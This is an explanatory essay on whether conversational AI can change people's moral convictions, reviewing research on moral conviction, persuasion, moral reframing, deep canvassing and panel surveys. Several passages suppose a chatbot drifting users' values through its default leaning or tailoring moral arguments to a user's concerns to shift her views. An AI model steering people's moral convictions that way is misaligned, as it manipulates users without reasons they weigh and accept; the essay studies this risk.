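# Can conversational AI change people's moral convictions over time?

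## What a moral conviction is and what would count as changing it

A moral conviction is an attitude that its holder sees as grounded in fundamental right and wrong. Many people hold their views on abortion, capital punishment or the treatment of animals in this way, and psychologists have generally found such views harder to change than ordinary opinions. People now consult chatbots about everyday matters and sometimes about what is right, so chatbots are a new possible influence on these convictions. Whether such conversations can change a moral conviction, in one sitting or over months of ordinary use, depends partly on what counts as a change.

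Suppose Ruth has not eaten meat for six years. At a family lunch her brother serves veal, and she thinks he did wrong. This is a moral judgment, an evaluation of how right or wrong a particular act is, and a researcher could record it on a rating scale. Ruth is also against eating meat in general. This is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable evaluation of a thing, person, act or policy. Her neighbour's attitude is just as negative, but because meat upsets his stomach. Ruth's attitude is a moral conviction because she sees eating meat as a matter of right and wrong, and would still see it that way in a country where everyone ate veal. Her conviction is based on a value, a general aim that shapes judgments across many situations. In Ruth's case the value is benevolence, which also governs what she gives to charity and how she treats junior colleagues.

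A person can easily have one of the four without the others. Ruth may excuse her grandmother's chicken soup. Her brother may care about benevolence as much as she does and still eat veal without guilt, never having connected the two. In *Values in Context*, Teas, Hanson and colleagues ran five studies with 3,327 participants, comparing the broad concerns that people found morally relevant, such as harm, fairness and loyalty, with their moral conviction on four issues. Liberals and conservatives differed in how their concerns and convictions were linked, but the differences weren't consistent across issues. That is a good reason to ask people about a conviction directly instead of inferring it from their values.

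*The Psychology of Moral Conviction* (Skitka, Hanson and colleagues, 2021) sorts attitudes into preferences, conventions and moral imperatives. A man who dislikes lamb has a preference, and does not mind if others eat it. A woman who skips meat on Fridays because her community does is following a convention, and does not expect people elsewhere to do the same. Ruth, who thinks eating meat is wrong whatever the law says or her friends think, sees avoiding it as a moral imperative. The paper also reports a meta-analysis of 21 issues, in which people with stronger moral conviction were more inclined to see their position as objectively true (a correlation of 0.50, where 1 would be a perfect match) and as valid everywhere (0.44).

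Ruth is unusual in seeing meat as a moral issue. Only about 2 to 6% of Americans call themselves vegetarian, and Skitka and colleagues infer that most attitudes to meat are preferences or conventions. By contrast, only 31% of Americans say that abortion is not a moral issue. A chatbot that shifted attitudes to meat in a general American sample would probably have shifted mostly tastes and habits, so we would learn little about Ruth from the result.

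### How researchers measure moral conviction

The standard way to measure moral conviction is to name an issue and ask people three questions about it. Skitka and colleagues list them: how much the respondent's feelings about the issue are "connected to your core moral beliefs or convictions", how much they rest on basic questions of right and wrong, and how much they rest on moral principles. Answers run from 1 (not at all) to 5 (very much). Some studies use only the first question or the first two.

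In research on moral conviction, the respondent decides whether an issue is a moral one. Other research programmes start from a theory of what morality covers and write their questions to fit it. Skitka and colleagues excluded from their review any study that called an issue moral without asking participants whether they saw it that way. Most chatbot experiments would not meet this criterion, since they recorded verdicts on short invented cases or opinions about policy without asking whether participants saw the issue as moral.

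Moral conviction gets its own score because other measures of a strong attitude pick up different things. Extremity is the distance of a rating from the midpoint of the scale, certainty is how sure the person is, and importance is how much the issue matters to them. Someone with a shellfish allergy may be completely against eating prawns, and certain about it, with no moral feeling on the matter. A butcher may find meat policy more important than Ruth does because his living depends on it. Ruth may be unsure about oysters while having no doubt that the question is a moral one. Moral conviction tends to accompany the other measures, but Skitka and colleagues note that importance and similar measures sometimes relate to other outcomes in the opposite direction from moral conviction. A researcher who used importance as a proxy could therefore get the sign of an effect wrong.

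The questions also have a weakness, because they measure how people classify their attitudes, and a person can reclassify an attitude without much else changing. If a chatbot discussed Ruth's neighbour's diet with him in moral language for half an hour, he might well score higher on the three items that evening and still eat exactly as before, for the same reasons. A higher score is better evidence of a changed conviction when it lasts, or when other signs of conviction change too.

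### Five ways a conviction can change

| What changes | How it might look in Ruth | What would register it |
|---|---|---|
| Position | She comes to think that eating meat is acceptable | The same agreement rating, before and after |
| Certainty | She still opposes it but is less sure | A question about how certain she is |
| Moral weight | She still avoids meat, now as a matter of taste | The moral conviction items |
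| Range of cases | She exempts mussels, or adds milk and eggs | Judgments on many separate cases |
| Behaviour | She orders chicken when travelling | Food diaries or purchase records |

A study may detect one of these changes and miss the rest. Suppose a researcher asks Ruth how wrong it is to eat meat, on a scale from 0 to 100, and she answers 85 both before and after a month with a chatbot. During that month she might have stopped condemning her brother, started to make exceptions for fish, or begun eating ham at conferences. A study can just as easily mistake another kind of change for a change in conviction. If the researcher presents a single story about a starving hiker who kills a rabbit, and Ruth becomes more lenient towards the hiker, she may have learned something about her own exceptions without changing her conviction.

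Loss of moral weight, or de-moralization, is the easiest change to overlook, because a person's position can stay the same. Psychologists have studied it much less than its opposite. In *Understanding the Process of Moralization*, Feinberg, Kovacheff and colleagues (2019) followed students through a semester-long university course that stressed the suffering of animals raised for meat, and ran two more studies in which participants watched videos on the subject over several sessions. They treat moralization as a continuum on which a person can move up or down each time they encounter the issue. Movement upwards was mainly explained by emotions such as disgust and guilt, and by what the psychologist Paul Rozin had called moral piggybacking, in which a person connects the issue with a principle they already hold, such as that killing is wrong. As Skitka and colleagues point out, some participants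 moralized meat less after seeing the material. In an average over the whole group, the upward and downward movements would partly cancel out.

Behaviour is an unreliable guide to moral conviction, and vice versa. Skitka and colleagues cite a study in which 60% of self-identified vegetarians reported having eaten meat in the previous 48 hours.

### Drift, revision and entrenchment

How a change came about matters as well as what changed. Suppose Ruth uses a chatbot most days for a year to plan meals, write work emails and occasionally complain about her brother.

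In one version of that year, she asks about mussels. The chatbot explains that they have no brain and gives the arguments for and against their feeling pain. She reads further, thinks it over for a week and decides that eating mussels is all right. This is revision, a change of moral view made in response to reasons or evidence that the person has weighed and accepts. It would also be revision if she had found the arguments in a book.

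In another version, nobody argues with her. The chatbot's meal plans treat chicken as one ingredient among others, and when she asks about her brother, the chatbot describes the matter as a difference in taste. By December she thinks of it that way too, but she can't name a reason that changed her mind. This is value drift, a gradual change in a person's moral views caused by repeated use of a chatbot and not by reasons the person has weighed and accepted. The term doesn't imply that the new view is better or worse, since a person can drift into a better view or reason carefully into a worse one.

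In a third version, the chatbot sides with Ruth each time she complains. By the end of the year she is more certain that meat-eating is wrong, and harsher about it. This is entrenchment, in which an existing view becomes more certain or more extreme. It can also be drift, if the change came from the chatbot's steady agreement and not from any new reason.

Real cases will be less clear than these, since people are good at finding reasons afterwards for views they came to in some other way. Two ratings can't distinguish revision from drift either, because Ruth's rating could fall from 85 to 60 whether she reasoned her way there or drifted. Telling them apart requires evidence about what caused the change and what she would accept on reflection.

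### Where a chatbot's leaning comes from

A chatbot can push people in some direction even if nobody has told it to persuade. Its default leaning, the slant it shows when not instructed to take a side, begins with the text the model is first trained on. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) compared the training documents of three open model families with the models' stances on eight policy issues and found a correlation of 0.88. Most of the models already showed the pattern before any further tuning. The correlation does not establish that the text produced the stances, and the issues were political ones such as migration and welfare. After this first training, the developer tunes the model on example answers, and then usually on pairs of answers with one marked as better. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues,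 2025) traced how the policy stances of small open models changed through both steps. On immigration, one set of example answers raised a model's probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, while another barely changed neutrality and raised support for immigration by 0.15. Training on the usual pairs then changed little, because the better and worse answers mostly took similar stances.

Developers also state their aims for their models. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe the values that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. They write that the document has a crucial role in training, but that the models' behaviour may not always match it. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which summarises the rules for its models, includes the aim of not steering users with an agenda. That aim is hard to meet fully on a question like Ruth's, because supplying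 a veal recipe without comment treats veal as ordinary food, and adding a note about calves treats it as a moral matter.

Recent models tended to find the use of animals for meat acceptable. In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) had 17 models label each of 1,003 short first-person remarks about using animals as either morally wrong or acceptable. One remark, for example, praised goose liver however it was produced. On average, the models labelled 28% of the remarks about meat wrong, compared with 49% of those about fur. Across all the remarks, the share labelled wrong ranged from 19% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 53% for Llama 3.3 70B. The newest of these models dates from mid-2025, and a forced choice between two labels is quite different from a conversation about dinner. The differences between models still matter for any study of long-term use, because a person who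 switches chatbots, or whose chatbot is updated, may end up using one with a different leaning.

### Reading the size of an effect

Most studies report an average shift in percentage points (pp), where 1 pp is one point on a scale from 0 to 100. In a hypothetical experiment, two groups of meat eaters rate how wrong it is to eat meat, and both start at an average of 40. The first group discusses meat with a chatbot, and its average rises to 48. The second group plans a holiday with the same chatbot, and its average rises to 42.

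The holiday planners are an active control, a comparison group that also talks with a chatbot but on an unrelated subject. Their 2-point rise may come from answering the same question twice or from guessing what the researchers hope to find, but it cannot come from arguments about meat. If the experimenters had recruited only people with very low ratings, some of the rise would also be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high or low ratings to be less extreme when taken again. Subtracting the control group's change leaves an effect of 8 − 2 = 6 percentage points.

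Cohen's d divides the same difference by the standard deviation, which measures how much people's ratings differ from one another. If the standard deviation is 24 points, d = 6/24 = 0.25, which is small by convention (0.2 is small and 0.8 is large). If people had agreed more closely to begin with, with a standard deviation of 12 points, the same 6 pp would give a d of 0.5.

Suppose that a month later the first group is at 45 and the control group is still at 42. The effect has shrunk to 3 pp, so persistence, the share of the immediate shift that remains at follow-up, is 50%. Because these figures are all averages, an effect of 6 pp could mean that everybody moved by 6 points, or that one person in ten went from 40 to 100 and the rest stayed where they were.

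## Experiments on how moral convictions resist influence

Long before they could test chatbots, psychologists measured how well moral convictions resist court rulings, majority opinion and written arguments. Many people with strong convictions still changed their minds, and some kinds of messages and conversations influenced them more than others.

### Authorities and majorities

The most famous experiments on obedience provide little evidence about whether moral convictions resist influence. In the 1960s, Stanley Milgram told volunteers to give a stranger what they believed were painful electric shocks, and many obeyed. He concluded that few people can resist an authority who orders them to act against basic moral standards. But Skitka and colleagues point out that nobody asked the volunteers whether they saw the situation in moral terms.

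Researchers have found that authorities have less influence on people who hold strong moral convictions about an issue. In 2006 the US Supreme Court upheld states' power to decide whether to legalize physician-assisted suicide. According to Skitka and colleagues, how strongly people moralized assisted suicide best predicted whether they accepted the ruling and thought it fair. Their earlier opinion of the Court mattered less. Opponents with strong moral convictions called the ruling unfair and non-binding even if they had previously thought the Court legitimate. The same pattern appeared when the Court later ruled against bans on same-sex marriage.

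Two laboratory studies in the same review also suggest that moral convictions resist influence. In one, participants read about a legal decision and filled in a questionnaire with a pen they had to return. They stole the pen more often when the decision went against their convictions than when it agreed with them. In the other, a group had to divide a donation to a charity whose aims either matched or contradicted the participant's position on abortion, and only some participants had a say. Those with strong convictions judged the choice of charity only by its aims, so having a say did not make them more willing to accept a charity they opposed.

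These findings concern what people think of an authority, not whether the authority changes their minds. Someone might resent the assisted suicide ruling and still come to accept assisted suicide months later. The evidence on peers has a similar gap. When Matthew Hornsey and colleagues told students that most of their university disagreed with them on a social issue, those with a strong moral basis for their view became more willing to speak out. Skitka and colleagues describe this nonconformity as public and behavioural. However, Aramovich, Lytle and Skitka (2012) note in *Opposing torture* that the students' defiance in Hornsey's 2007 experiments appeared in their stated intentions, not their actions.

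*Opposing torture* is a more direct test because it measured the same attitude before and after the pressure. The participants were 170 psychology undergraduates who had said in an earlier questionnaire that they opposed interrogating suspected terrorists with methods such as sleep deprivation and waterboarding. Each sat at a computer, believing that four other students were connected and that all five would soon meet to write a joint statement. The other four were fictitious, and their opinions appeared about ten seconds apart: strong support for the methods, moderate support, slight support, strong support. The real student always answered last, then answered again in private after disconnecting. For some students, the experimenters changed the slight support to slight opposition, which gave them an ally. Seven students who suspected the trick were excluded, leaving 163.

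On a scale from −3 (strongly oppose) to +3 (strongly support), the students' average answer about torture went from −2.28 in the questionnaire to −0.20 in front of the group, after an exchange of about five minutes. In private it was −0.23, so they were not just being polite. In front of the group, 80% were less opposed than in the questionnaire, 17% gave the same answer and 2% were more opposed.

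Students with stronger moral conviction, measured from 1 to 5, shifted less. Each extra point of conviction left them 0.32 points less favourable to torture, both in public and in private, after controlling for certainty, importance, religious conviction and the presence of an ally. The average student had a conviction score of 3.71 and moved by about 2.1 points. At that rate, a student with the highest possible score would have moved by about 1.7. Conviction explained only 2% of the variation in the answers. An ally who dissented mildly had a larger effect, keeping students 0.86 points closer to their original opposition, about as much as 2.7 extra points of moral conviction. Students whose opposition was more religious, if anything, shifted slightly more in front of the group.

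The experiment had no group that answered twice without pressure. Because the researchers had selected opponents of torture, some of the shift is probably regression to the mean, and students who began at −3 had no room to become more opposed. The effect of the ally is better evidence that the group influenced students, because the experimenters decided who had an ally, though they could not decide who had a strong moral conviction.

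### Making an attitude moral by calling it moral

Students with a strong conviction about torture may also have read more about it, argued about it with friends, or grown up in a family that talked about human rights. Any of these could make them harder to sway. Aramovich and colleagues measured certainty and importance, so they could control for them, but they could not control for every other difference between students.

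*Making It Moral* (Luttrell et al., 2016) describes three experiments in which researchers led randomly chosen participants to see an attitude as moral. In one, 73 students wrote down their thoughts about recycling, and a computer program appeared to analyse them. It told half the students that their thoughts reflected moral beliefs and the other half that their thoughts reflected practical concerns, but the researchers had fixed this feedback beforehand. The labels made no difference to how much the students liked recycling. All the students then read an essay against recycling, and those given the moral label changed their attitudes less.

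The essay may have been more persuasive to the students with the practical label because its arguments were practical. The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with 100 adults recruited online and an essay that made both moral and practical arguments. The moral label again made people harder to persuade. Another experiment in the series concerned an invented plan for compulsory final-year exams. Among students who had come to see their opinion of the plan as moral, willingness to sign a petition or vote for it matched their opinion more closely. Luttrell reports 138 students, while Ohio State University's *To strengthen an opinion, simply say it is based on morality* (2016) reports 183.

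These experiments are stronger evidence than a correlation because of random assignment. On average, the people with the moral label should have been like the others in knowledge, upbringing and other unmeasured traits. If they changed their views less, the label is the most likely reason.

The label's effect is less clear. Everyone in the recycling experiments received either the moral or the practical label, so the practical label may have made attitudes easier to change as much as the moral label made them harder to change. Without an unlabelled group, the experiments can't separate the two effects. In the exam experiment, some of the comparison students were told that their thoughts reflected the value of equality. Sonia Chopra, a litigation consultant who wrote a response to Luttrell's article, objected that many people would regard equality as a moral value too. The attitudes were also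 rather mild, and the researchers measured resistance within a single session. A student who has just heard that recycling is a moral matter is in a very different position from someone like Ruth, who hasn't eaten meat for six years.

Still, the result suggests that reclassifying an attitude as moral can by itself make it harder to change, at least for a few minutes.

Researchers have also raised moral conviction with pictures. *Attitude moralization* (Skitka, Wisneski and Brandt, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants identified words and images flashed on a screen, supposedly as a test of recognition. Some saw aborted fetuses, others cruelty to animals or overflowing toilets, and others furniture. They then answered questions about abortion in what they thought was a separate study. Moral conviction about abortion rose only among those who had seen the fetuses long enough to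 recognize them (250 milliseconds rather than 14). Participants' views of how important the issue was did not change. The researchers found the same result in a second experiment and traced it to disgust, not to anger or thoughts of harm. They did not test whether the stronger conviction was also harder to change.

### Moral arguments against moral attitudes

Findings vary more when the pressure is a written argument. Luttrell and Togans (2021), who studied whether moralized attitudes last over time, cite experiments in which people with such attitudes were less swayed by persuasive arguments. Skitka and colleagues call the evidence mixed and think much depends on the message. In their reading, moral convictions resist arguments about practicalities or consequences well, but are less resistant to arguments from moral rules or messages that provoke anger and disgust.

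Luttrell, Philipp-Muller and Petty (2019) tested the idea directly in *Challenging Moral Attitudes With Moral Messages*. As Luttrell describes one of their two studies, the participants were several hundred Americans who favoured legalizing marijuana. Some said they held this opinion for moral reasons, and others said morality had nothing to do with it. Half of all the participants, chosen at random, read an essay entitled "Legalizing Marijuana: Harmful and Immoral", which argued that legalization would unfairly hurt marginalized groups and create exploitative industries. The others read "Legalizing Marijuana: Unwise and Impractical", which discussed the cost of legalization and the difficulty of regulating marijuana. The two sets of arguments were equally compelling on average.

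Among readers of the practical essay, the familiar pattern held: the more moral the attitude, the less it changed. The pattern did not hold among readers of the moral essay. People with moral reasons for supporting legalization changed more after the moral essay than after the practical one. For people without moral reasons, the moral essay was no more persuasive than the practical one and sometimes less so. The researchers found the same pattern for recycling. The moral arguments removed most of the extra resistance that comes with a moral attitude, which is not enough to conclude that they defeat moral convictions. The experiments also measured opinions on policy, and measured the change immediately after participants finished reading.

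While *Opposing torture* tried to weaken people's opposition to torture, critics of torture try to strengthen it, often by arguing that torture does not work. In two survey experiments with American adults, *Persuasive and Unpersuasive Critiques of Torture* (2022) found that the great majority did not endorse such pragmatic arguments. People are unlikely to change their view of torture because of an argument they reject at the outset.

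Moral reframing goes further than moral argument by choosing a moral value to suit the audience. In *The moral roots of environmental attitudes*, Feinberg and Willer (2013) found that American liberals tended to see the environment in moral terms and conservatives did not. They also found that environmental newspaper columns and public service advertisements mostly appealed to harm and care, which liberals emphasize more than conservatives do. They then wrote an environmental message that focused on purity, describing the contamination of land, water and bodies. Among people who read it, the gap between liberals' and conservatives' environmental attitudes largely disappeared.

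The conservatives in this experiment mostly had no moral conviction about the environment, so it doesn't show that reframing can overcome moral conviction, though people often cite it as evidence of that. The message gave them a moral reason to care about an issue they had not seen in moral terms. A later study by the same researchers, from 2015, is a better test. It found that describing gay couples as proud and patriotic Americans made American conservatives more favourable to same-sex marriage.

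Matching arguments to people's moral concerns has also failed to make them more persuasive. Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral frames are persuasive and moralize attitudes*, predicted that arguments about harm would work best on people whose attitudes rested on harm, and arguments about liberty on people whose attitudes rested on liberty. They asked 2,151 Americans about police surveillance technology, and every message worked about equally well, whatever a person's attitude rested on. This result deserves some weight because the sample was large and the researchers had publicly committed to their prediction in advance. But the technology was new to most people, who may not have had settled moral reasons for a message to match.

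Persuasive messages may also work better when they concede something to the reader. In work reported by the British Psychological Society, Mengran Xu and Richard Petty showed 375 Americans messages about gun control and free speech for Nazis. People who held their views on moral grounds were more open to the opposing view, though they did not necessarily adopt it, after a message that acknowledged some merit in their own position than after a one-sided message.

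### Practical arguments and de-moralization

Kodapanakkal and colleagues measured both moral conviction and position in three studies, the first of which was the surveillance study. In all three, Americans read about a technology, either crime surveillance or an algorithm for choosing whom to hire. Some read only a neutral description. Others also read moral objections, for example that the technology was harmful, biased or a violation of liberty, and the rest read that it was expensive and inefficient. In the first two studies, participants gave their views about a week before reading the message and again right afterwards. In the third, they gave them only afterwards. The figures below are differences from the group that read only the neutral description, in Cohen's d.

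| Study and message | Support for the technology | Moral conviction |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance (2,151 people), harm | −0.44 | +0.24 |
| Surveillance, liberty | −0.42 | +0.16 |
| Surveillance, cost | −0.43 | −0.10 |
| Hiring (1,590 people), harm and fairness | −0.44 | +0.22 |
| Hiring, cost | −0.46 | −0.15 |
| Hiring (1,015 people), harm and fairness | −0.78 | +0.55 |
| Hiring, cost | −0.67 | −0.20 |

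Both kinds of message turned people against the technology to a similar degree. But the moral messages made people see the issue as more of a moral one, while the messages about cost made them see it as less of one, which is experimental evidence of de-moralization. The fall in conviction was small, and in the surveillance study it could have been chance (p = 0.08). It appeared in all three studies, however, and the researchers had predicted it for the second and third.

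In the third study, people who read the message about cost became more certain of their position (d = 0.20) and more extreme in it (d = 0.44), but their moral conviction fell. Measuring certainty alone would have wrongly suggested that their moral conviction had grown.

Part of the explanation may be that a person who has just decided to oppose a hiring algorithm because it costs too much will report that her position has less to do with right and wrong. The data fit this, since readers of the practical message thought more about financial cost, and people who thought more about cost had weaker moral convictions. Readers of the moral message reported more anger and disgust, consistent with the experiment with the abortion pictures. They were also less willing to compromise in a game played for money (d = −0.16). Although the practical message weakened moral conviction, its readers were not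 noticeably more willing to compromise than people who had read the neutral description.

Practical arguments may not have the same effect on an old and deeply held conviction. Before reading anything, participants scored around the upper middle of the seven-point conviction scale, but they had probably not thought about hiring algorithms very often. The marijuana study suggests that people with strong moral reasons are unmoved by practical arguments. If they don't absorb the argument, it is unlikely to change how they classify the issue. These studies also did not survey participants again a month later.

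### Conversations on the doorstep

The experiments described so far used a short message or a staged exchange. Canvassers in the United States developed a different method, deep canvassing, in which they ask people about their own experiences, listen without judging the answers, and tell stories of their own. Broockman and Kalla (2016), in *Durably reducing transphobia*, tested it in Miami, where 56 canvassers visited 501 voters. The canvassers talked with some voters for about ten minutes about transgender people, and encouraged them to recall a time when others had judged them for being different and to see the issue from a transgender person's side. They talked with the other voters about recycling, as an active control.

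The voters answered follow-up surveys that they had no obvious reason to connect with the visit. Prejudice against transgender people fell and was still lower three months later. Support for a law against discrimination rose, and the increase persisted after voters encountered opposing arguments. Whether the canvasser was transgender made little difference. Both the duration of the effect and its resistance to counterarguments are unusual in persuasion research.

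In *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), Kalla and Broockman tested which part of the method changes attitudes. When canvassers discussed immigration using arguments alone, voters' attitudes did not change. When the conversation also included a non-judgmental exchange of stories, attitudes shifted by about 0.08 standard deviations, and the shift lasted at least four months. This is a small effect for a visit by a trained volunteer, but most written messages have no demonstrated effect after four months.

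Both trials measured prejudice and policy opinions, but did not select voters for moral conviction. For many Americans, views on transgender people and immigration are moral matters, but for many others they are closer to discomfort or habit. A voter who had never thought much about transgender people could have become friendlier without giving up any conviction. The trials therefore show that a short deep canvassing conversation can have lasting effects on a contested subject. Whether it works as well on the people who feel most strongly about right and wrong remains to be tested.

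### How much resistance there is, and ways round it

In this research, "resistant" people are those who change their views less than others do. Students with strong convictions about torture changed their views less than students with weak ones, and people who had heard that their view of recycling was moral gave up less of it. None of the experiments identified a level of conviction at which people stop changing their minds. A chatbot could therefore shift the average opinion on a moralized issue by a few points without contradicting the research on moral conviction. A more informative test would be whether people with the strongest convictions shifted less than the rest, which a chatbot experiment can show only if it measures conviction beforehand.

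Some of the reasons for resistance may also apply less to a chatbot. Aramovich and colleagues expected people with moral convictions to resist a majority because they don't want acceptance from those whose morals they reject and feel no need for guidance on a question whose answer seems obvious. Users may not see a chatbot that has politely helped them with a tax return as a moral opponent. None of these experiments involved a chatbot, so this is speculation, but it is a reason not to assume that the resistance carries over in full.

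Moral matching suits a chatbot well. It could ask Ruth why she objects to meat, learn that she cares about suffering and little about tradition or purity, and then argue from suffering that mussels are acceptable. Human advocates can do the same if they are willing. In *Willingness to Use Moral Reframing*, 249 American liberals chose a message to persuade an imagined conservative audience about the environment, and 73% picked the one that appealed to conservative values. Those who objected to using that message mostly worried about integrity. A chatbot can write either message in seconds, though its developer may have rules about when it should. Researchers have since tried both moral matching and canvassing-style conversations with chatbots.

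Practical talk is a less obvious route because no one has to argue about morality. Over a year of planning meals with a chatbot, Ruth would read far more about the practical side of meat than participants in the hiring studies read about the cost of an algorithm. It is unknown whether this would reduce the moral weight of a conviction as old as hers, but this route most resembles ordinary chatbot use.

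A chatbot can also make people's convictions more resistant to change. Luttrell's experiments suggest that if a chatbot tells Ruth, whenever her diet comes up, that it expresses her deepest principles, the next argument she hears against the diet will have less effect, even if it is a good one.

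## Surveys that follow the same people for years

People's moral views change a little even if they never talk to a chatbot. To judge whether a year of chatbot use had changed Ruth's views, a researcher would need to know how much they would have changed anyway. The best evidence comes from panels, which are surveys that ask the same people the same questions again after days, months or years.

### Whether moralized attitudes last longer

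Luttrell and Togans tested whether moralized attitudes, which tend to resist arguments, also last longer when no experimenter is trying to change them. In five studies, they asked people about their attitudes and how much each was based on core moral beliefs, then asked about the same attitudes again later.

| People at follow-up | Average gap | Topics | Less moralized | More moralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
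| 454 students | 58 days | Alcohol | 0.67 | 0.83 |
| 148 students | 23 days | Barack Obama, Muslims, football, fast food, coffee | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| 136 students | 4.5 days | Gambling, organic food, immigration reform, gun control, police | 0.65 | 0.74 |
| 85 students | 18 days | Modified food, recycling, vegetarianism, Donald Trump, Walmart | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| 572 online workers | 30 days | Affirmative action, marijuana, same-sex marriage | 0.79 | 0.88 |
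| All 1,395 | | 19 topics | 0.73 | 0.85 |

The last two columns give the share of an initial difference between two people that remained at follow-up. If two people with strongly moralized attitudes started 10 points apart, they were on average 8.5 points apart later. With weakly moralized attitudes, the gap shrank to 7.3 points. (Strong and weak here mean one standard deviation above and below the average.)

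The pooled difference is small but very unlikely to be due to chance. How far people moralized an attitude accounted for about 2% of the variation in later attitudes, partly because even the less moralized attitudes were fairly stable. The difference was clear for Trump and same-sex marriage, weak for affirmative action and the police, and reversed for coffee and recycling. Nearly all the students liked recycling, so the reversal there may not mean much. The difference was no larger for topics that people generally regard as moral.

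We can learn little from these results about periods as long as a year. Luttrell and Togans surveyed 149 of the students again after a year, but only about alcohol. They found the same pattern, though it was weaker.

Attitudes were also no more stable over four or five days than over two months. The comparison is rough because the topics differed, but if attitudes had been changing steadily, people's answers should have been much more consistent over the shorter gap. Something that operates within days must explain a good part of the change.

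### How stable people come to look changeable

Moral judgments about invented cases also vary from week to week. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save five. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the decision-maker should do it, then rated the same dilemmas again about a week later. They changed 49% of their ratings, by nearly two points on average, and in 14% of cases they crossed the midpoint between "should" and "should not".

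Few of these changes look like considered revisions. Most people who changed their minds for good reasons would presumably keep their new view, but when 241 of the participants returned after another week, those who had changed a rating once were more likely to change it again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them, and they made about a sixth of the changes, roughly in proportion to their number.

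The correlation between the two sets of ratings was 0.66. Psychologists call this kind of correlation a measure's test-retest reliability, and many regard 0.70 as adequate. A questionnaire can score below 0.70 even if nobody changes their mind.

Suppose a thousand people have views about eating meat that never change. On a scale from 0 to 100, where a higher score means eating meat is more wrong, their true positions average 50, with a standard deviation of 20. Each time a researcher surveys them, their answers differ from their true positions by random amounts with a standard deviation of 15, because of a bad mood, a hasty reading or a slip of the mouse. The variance of the answers is 20² + 15² = 625, of which only 400 comes from real differences between people, so the correlation between answers on two occasions will be 400/625 = 0.64.

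If positions and errors both follow a bell curve, half of these people will give two answers more than 14 points apart, and about 28% will switch sides of the midpoint. A researcher with only these two surveys might report that more than a quarter of them had changed their minds about meat, when none had. The same noise produces regression to the mean when a chatbot study selects people with extreme ratings. Asking four such questions each time and averaging the answers would halve the noise and raise the correlation to 0.88.

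The number of questions became the main issue in a dispute over moral foundations theory, which holds that people's moral views come from intuitive concerns about harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong cite two sets of retest correlations for the standard questionnaire, 0.68 to 0.82 and 0.46 to 0.75. In *Intuitive Ethics and Political Orientations*, Smith, Alford and colleagues found that individuals' scores varied substantially over time and concluded that the foundations were not the stable traits the theory requires.

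Haidt replied in *Are moral foundations heritable?* that the first survey of Australian twins, around 2008, had used only two questions for each concern. In his own data from 28,596 people, the average reliability was 0.74 with six questions per concern and 0.53 with those two. Reliability here measures how consistently people answer the questions about one concern at a single sitting. Haidt compared the method to using two drawings by his eight-year-old son to judge whether a mountain had moved. He helped develop the theory, so he isn't a neutral judge, but the reliability figures support his objection. They show that two questions are too few to tell whether people's moral foundations are stable, but they leave open whether the foundations are in fact stable.

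### Telling lasting change from noise

A third survey makes it easier to separate real change from noise. Suppose Ruth rates the wrongness of eating meat at 85 in 2006 and at 60 in 2008. If she has changed her mind, the best guess for her 2010 answer is 60, because her 2006 answer is out of date. If her view is settled and both answers contain noise, the best guess is their average, 72.5.

Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a test. In their active updating model, each change carries over into later answers. In their settled dispositions model, people depart from a fixed baseline for a while and then return to it. They combined the two in one equation:

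expected third answer = α + β × [φ × second answer + (1 − φ) × first answer]

Here α is a constant and β measures how well the earlier answers predict the third. The weight φ is 0.5 if both earlier answers are equally useful for predicting the third, as they should be when views are settled. It moves towards 1 as lasting change becomes more common.

The researchers applied the test to 183 questions from the General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. Its panels between 2006 and 2014 interviewed the same people three times over four years. The questions covered attitudes, policy opinions and habits, but did not measure moral conviction. For 75 of them, including many on abortion, civil liberties, race and gender, the researchers found no sign of updating. Most of the rest had a φ only slightly above 0.5. The exceptions included party membership, all six questions on gay rights, and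 confidence in the leaders of the executive branch, where the president had changed between surveys. Some moral questions, including those on abortion after rape and the morality of premarital sex, also showed updating, with no obvious public event to explain it. On a few others, such as whether doctors should let terminally ill patients die, updating appeared only in people aged 30 or under.

On the question about abortion after rape, most changes of answer were temporary and lasting change was rare. Of 2,259 people, 257 switched between yes and no from the first survey to the second. If all the switches had been noise, about half of these people, or 129, would have given their new answer again in the third survey, but 147 did. Kiley and Vaisey count the 18 extra people, less than 1% of the sample, as the evidence of lasting change. This may be slightly too low. Since 110 people switched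 back, it seems that about 110 others kept their new answer by chance, which would leave 37 lasting changes, or 1.6% of the sample.

A follow-up paper, *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021), analysed the three panels separately with another statistical method. The settled model fitted better in 71% of 536 comparisons and the updating model in 16%, with the rest unclear. The updating model fitted better in every panel for only three questions, which were about reading a newspaper, going to a bar and having a gun at home. Because the follow-up used the same survey data, it is a check on the researchers' method and not an independent replication.

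The test would miss a shift that moved everyone the same distance in the same direction, because the constant α would absorb it and φ would not reflect it. A popular chatbot with a consistent default leaning might cause such a shift. Four years is also a short time to observe events that change people. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) cites growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes and values change after major life transitions, which conflicts with the conclusion that lasting change is rare after youth.

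### Values over decades

Values should be more stable than attitudes because they are more general, but they are hard to measure well. *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* (Leijen, van Herk and Bardi, 2022) followed 1,599 Dutch people for 12 years and measured nine values, including some that are not moral in the everyday sense, such as hedonism, alongside some that are, such as benevolence. Scores on the same value had an average correlation of 0.53 between surveys a year apart and 0.44 between surveys 12 years apart.

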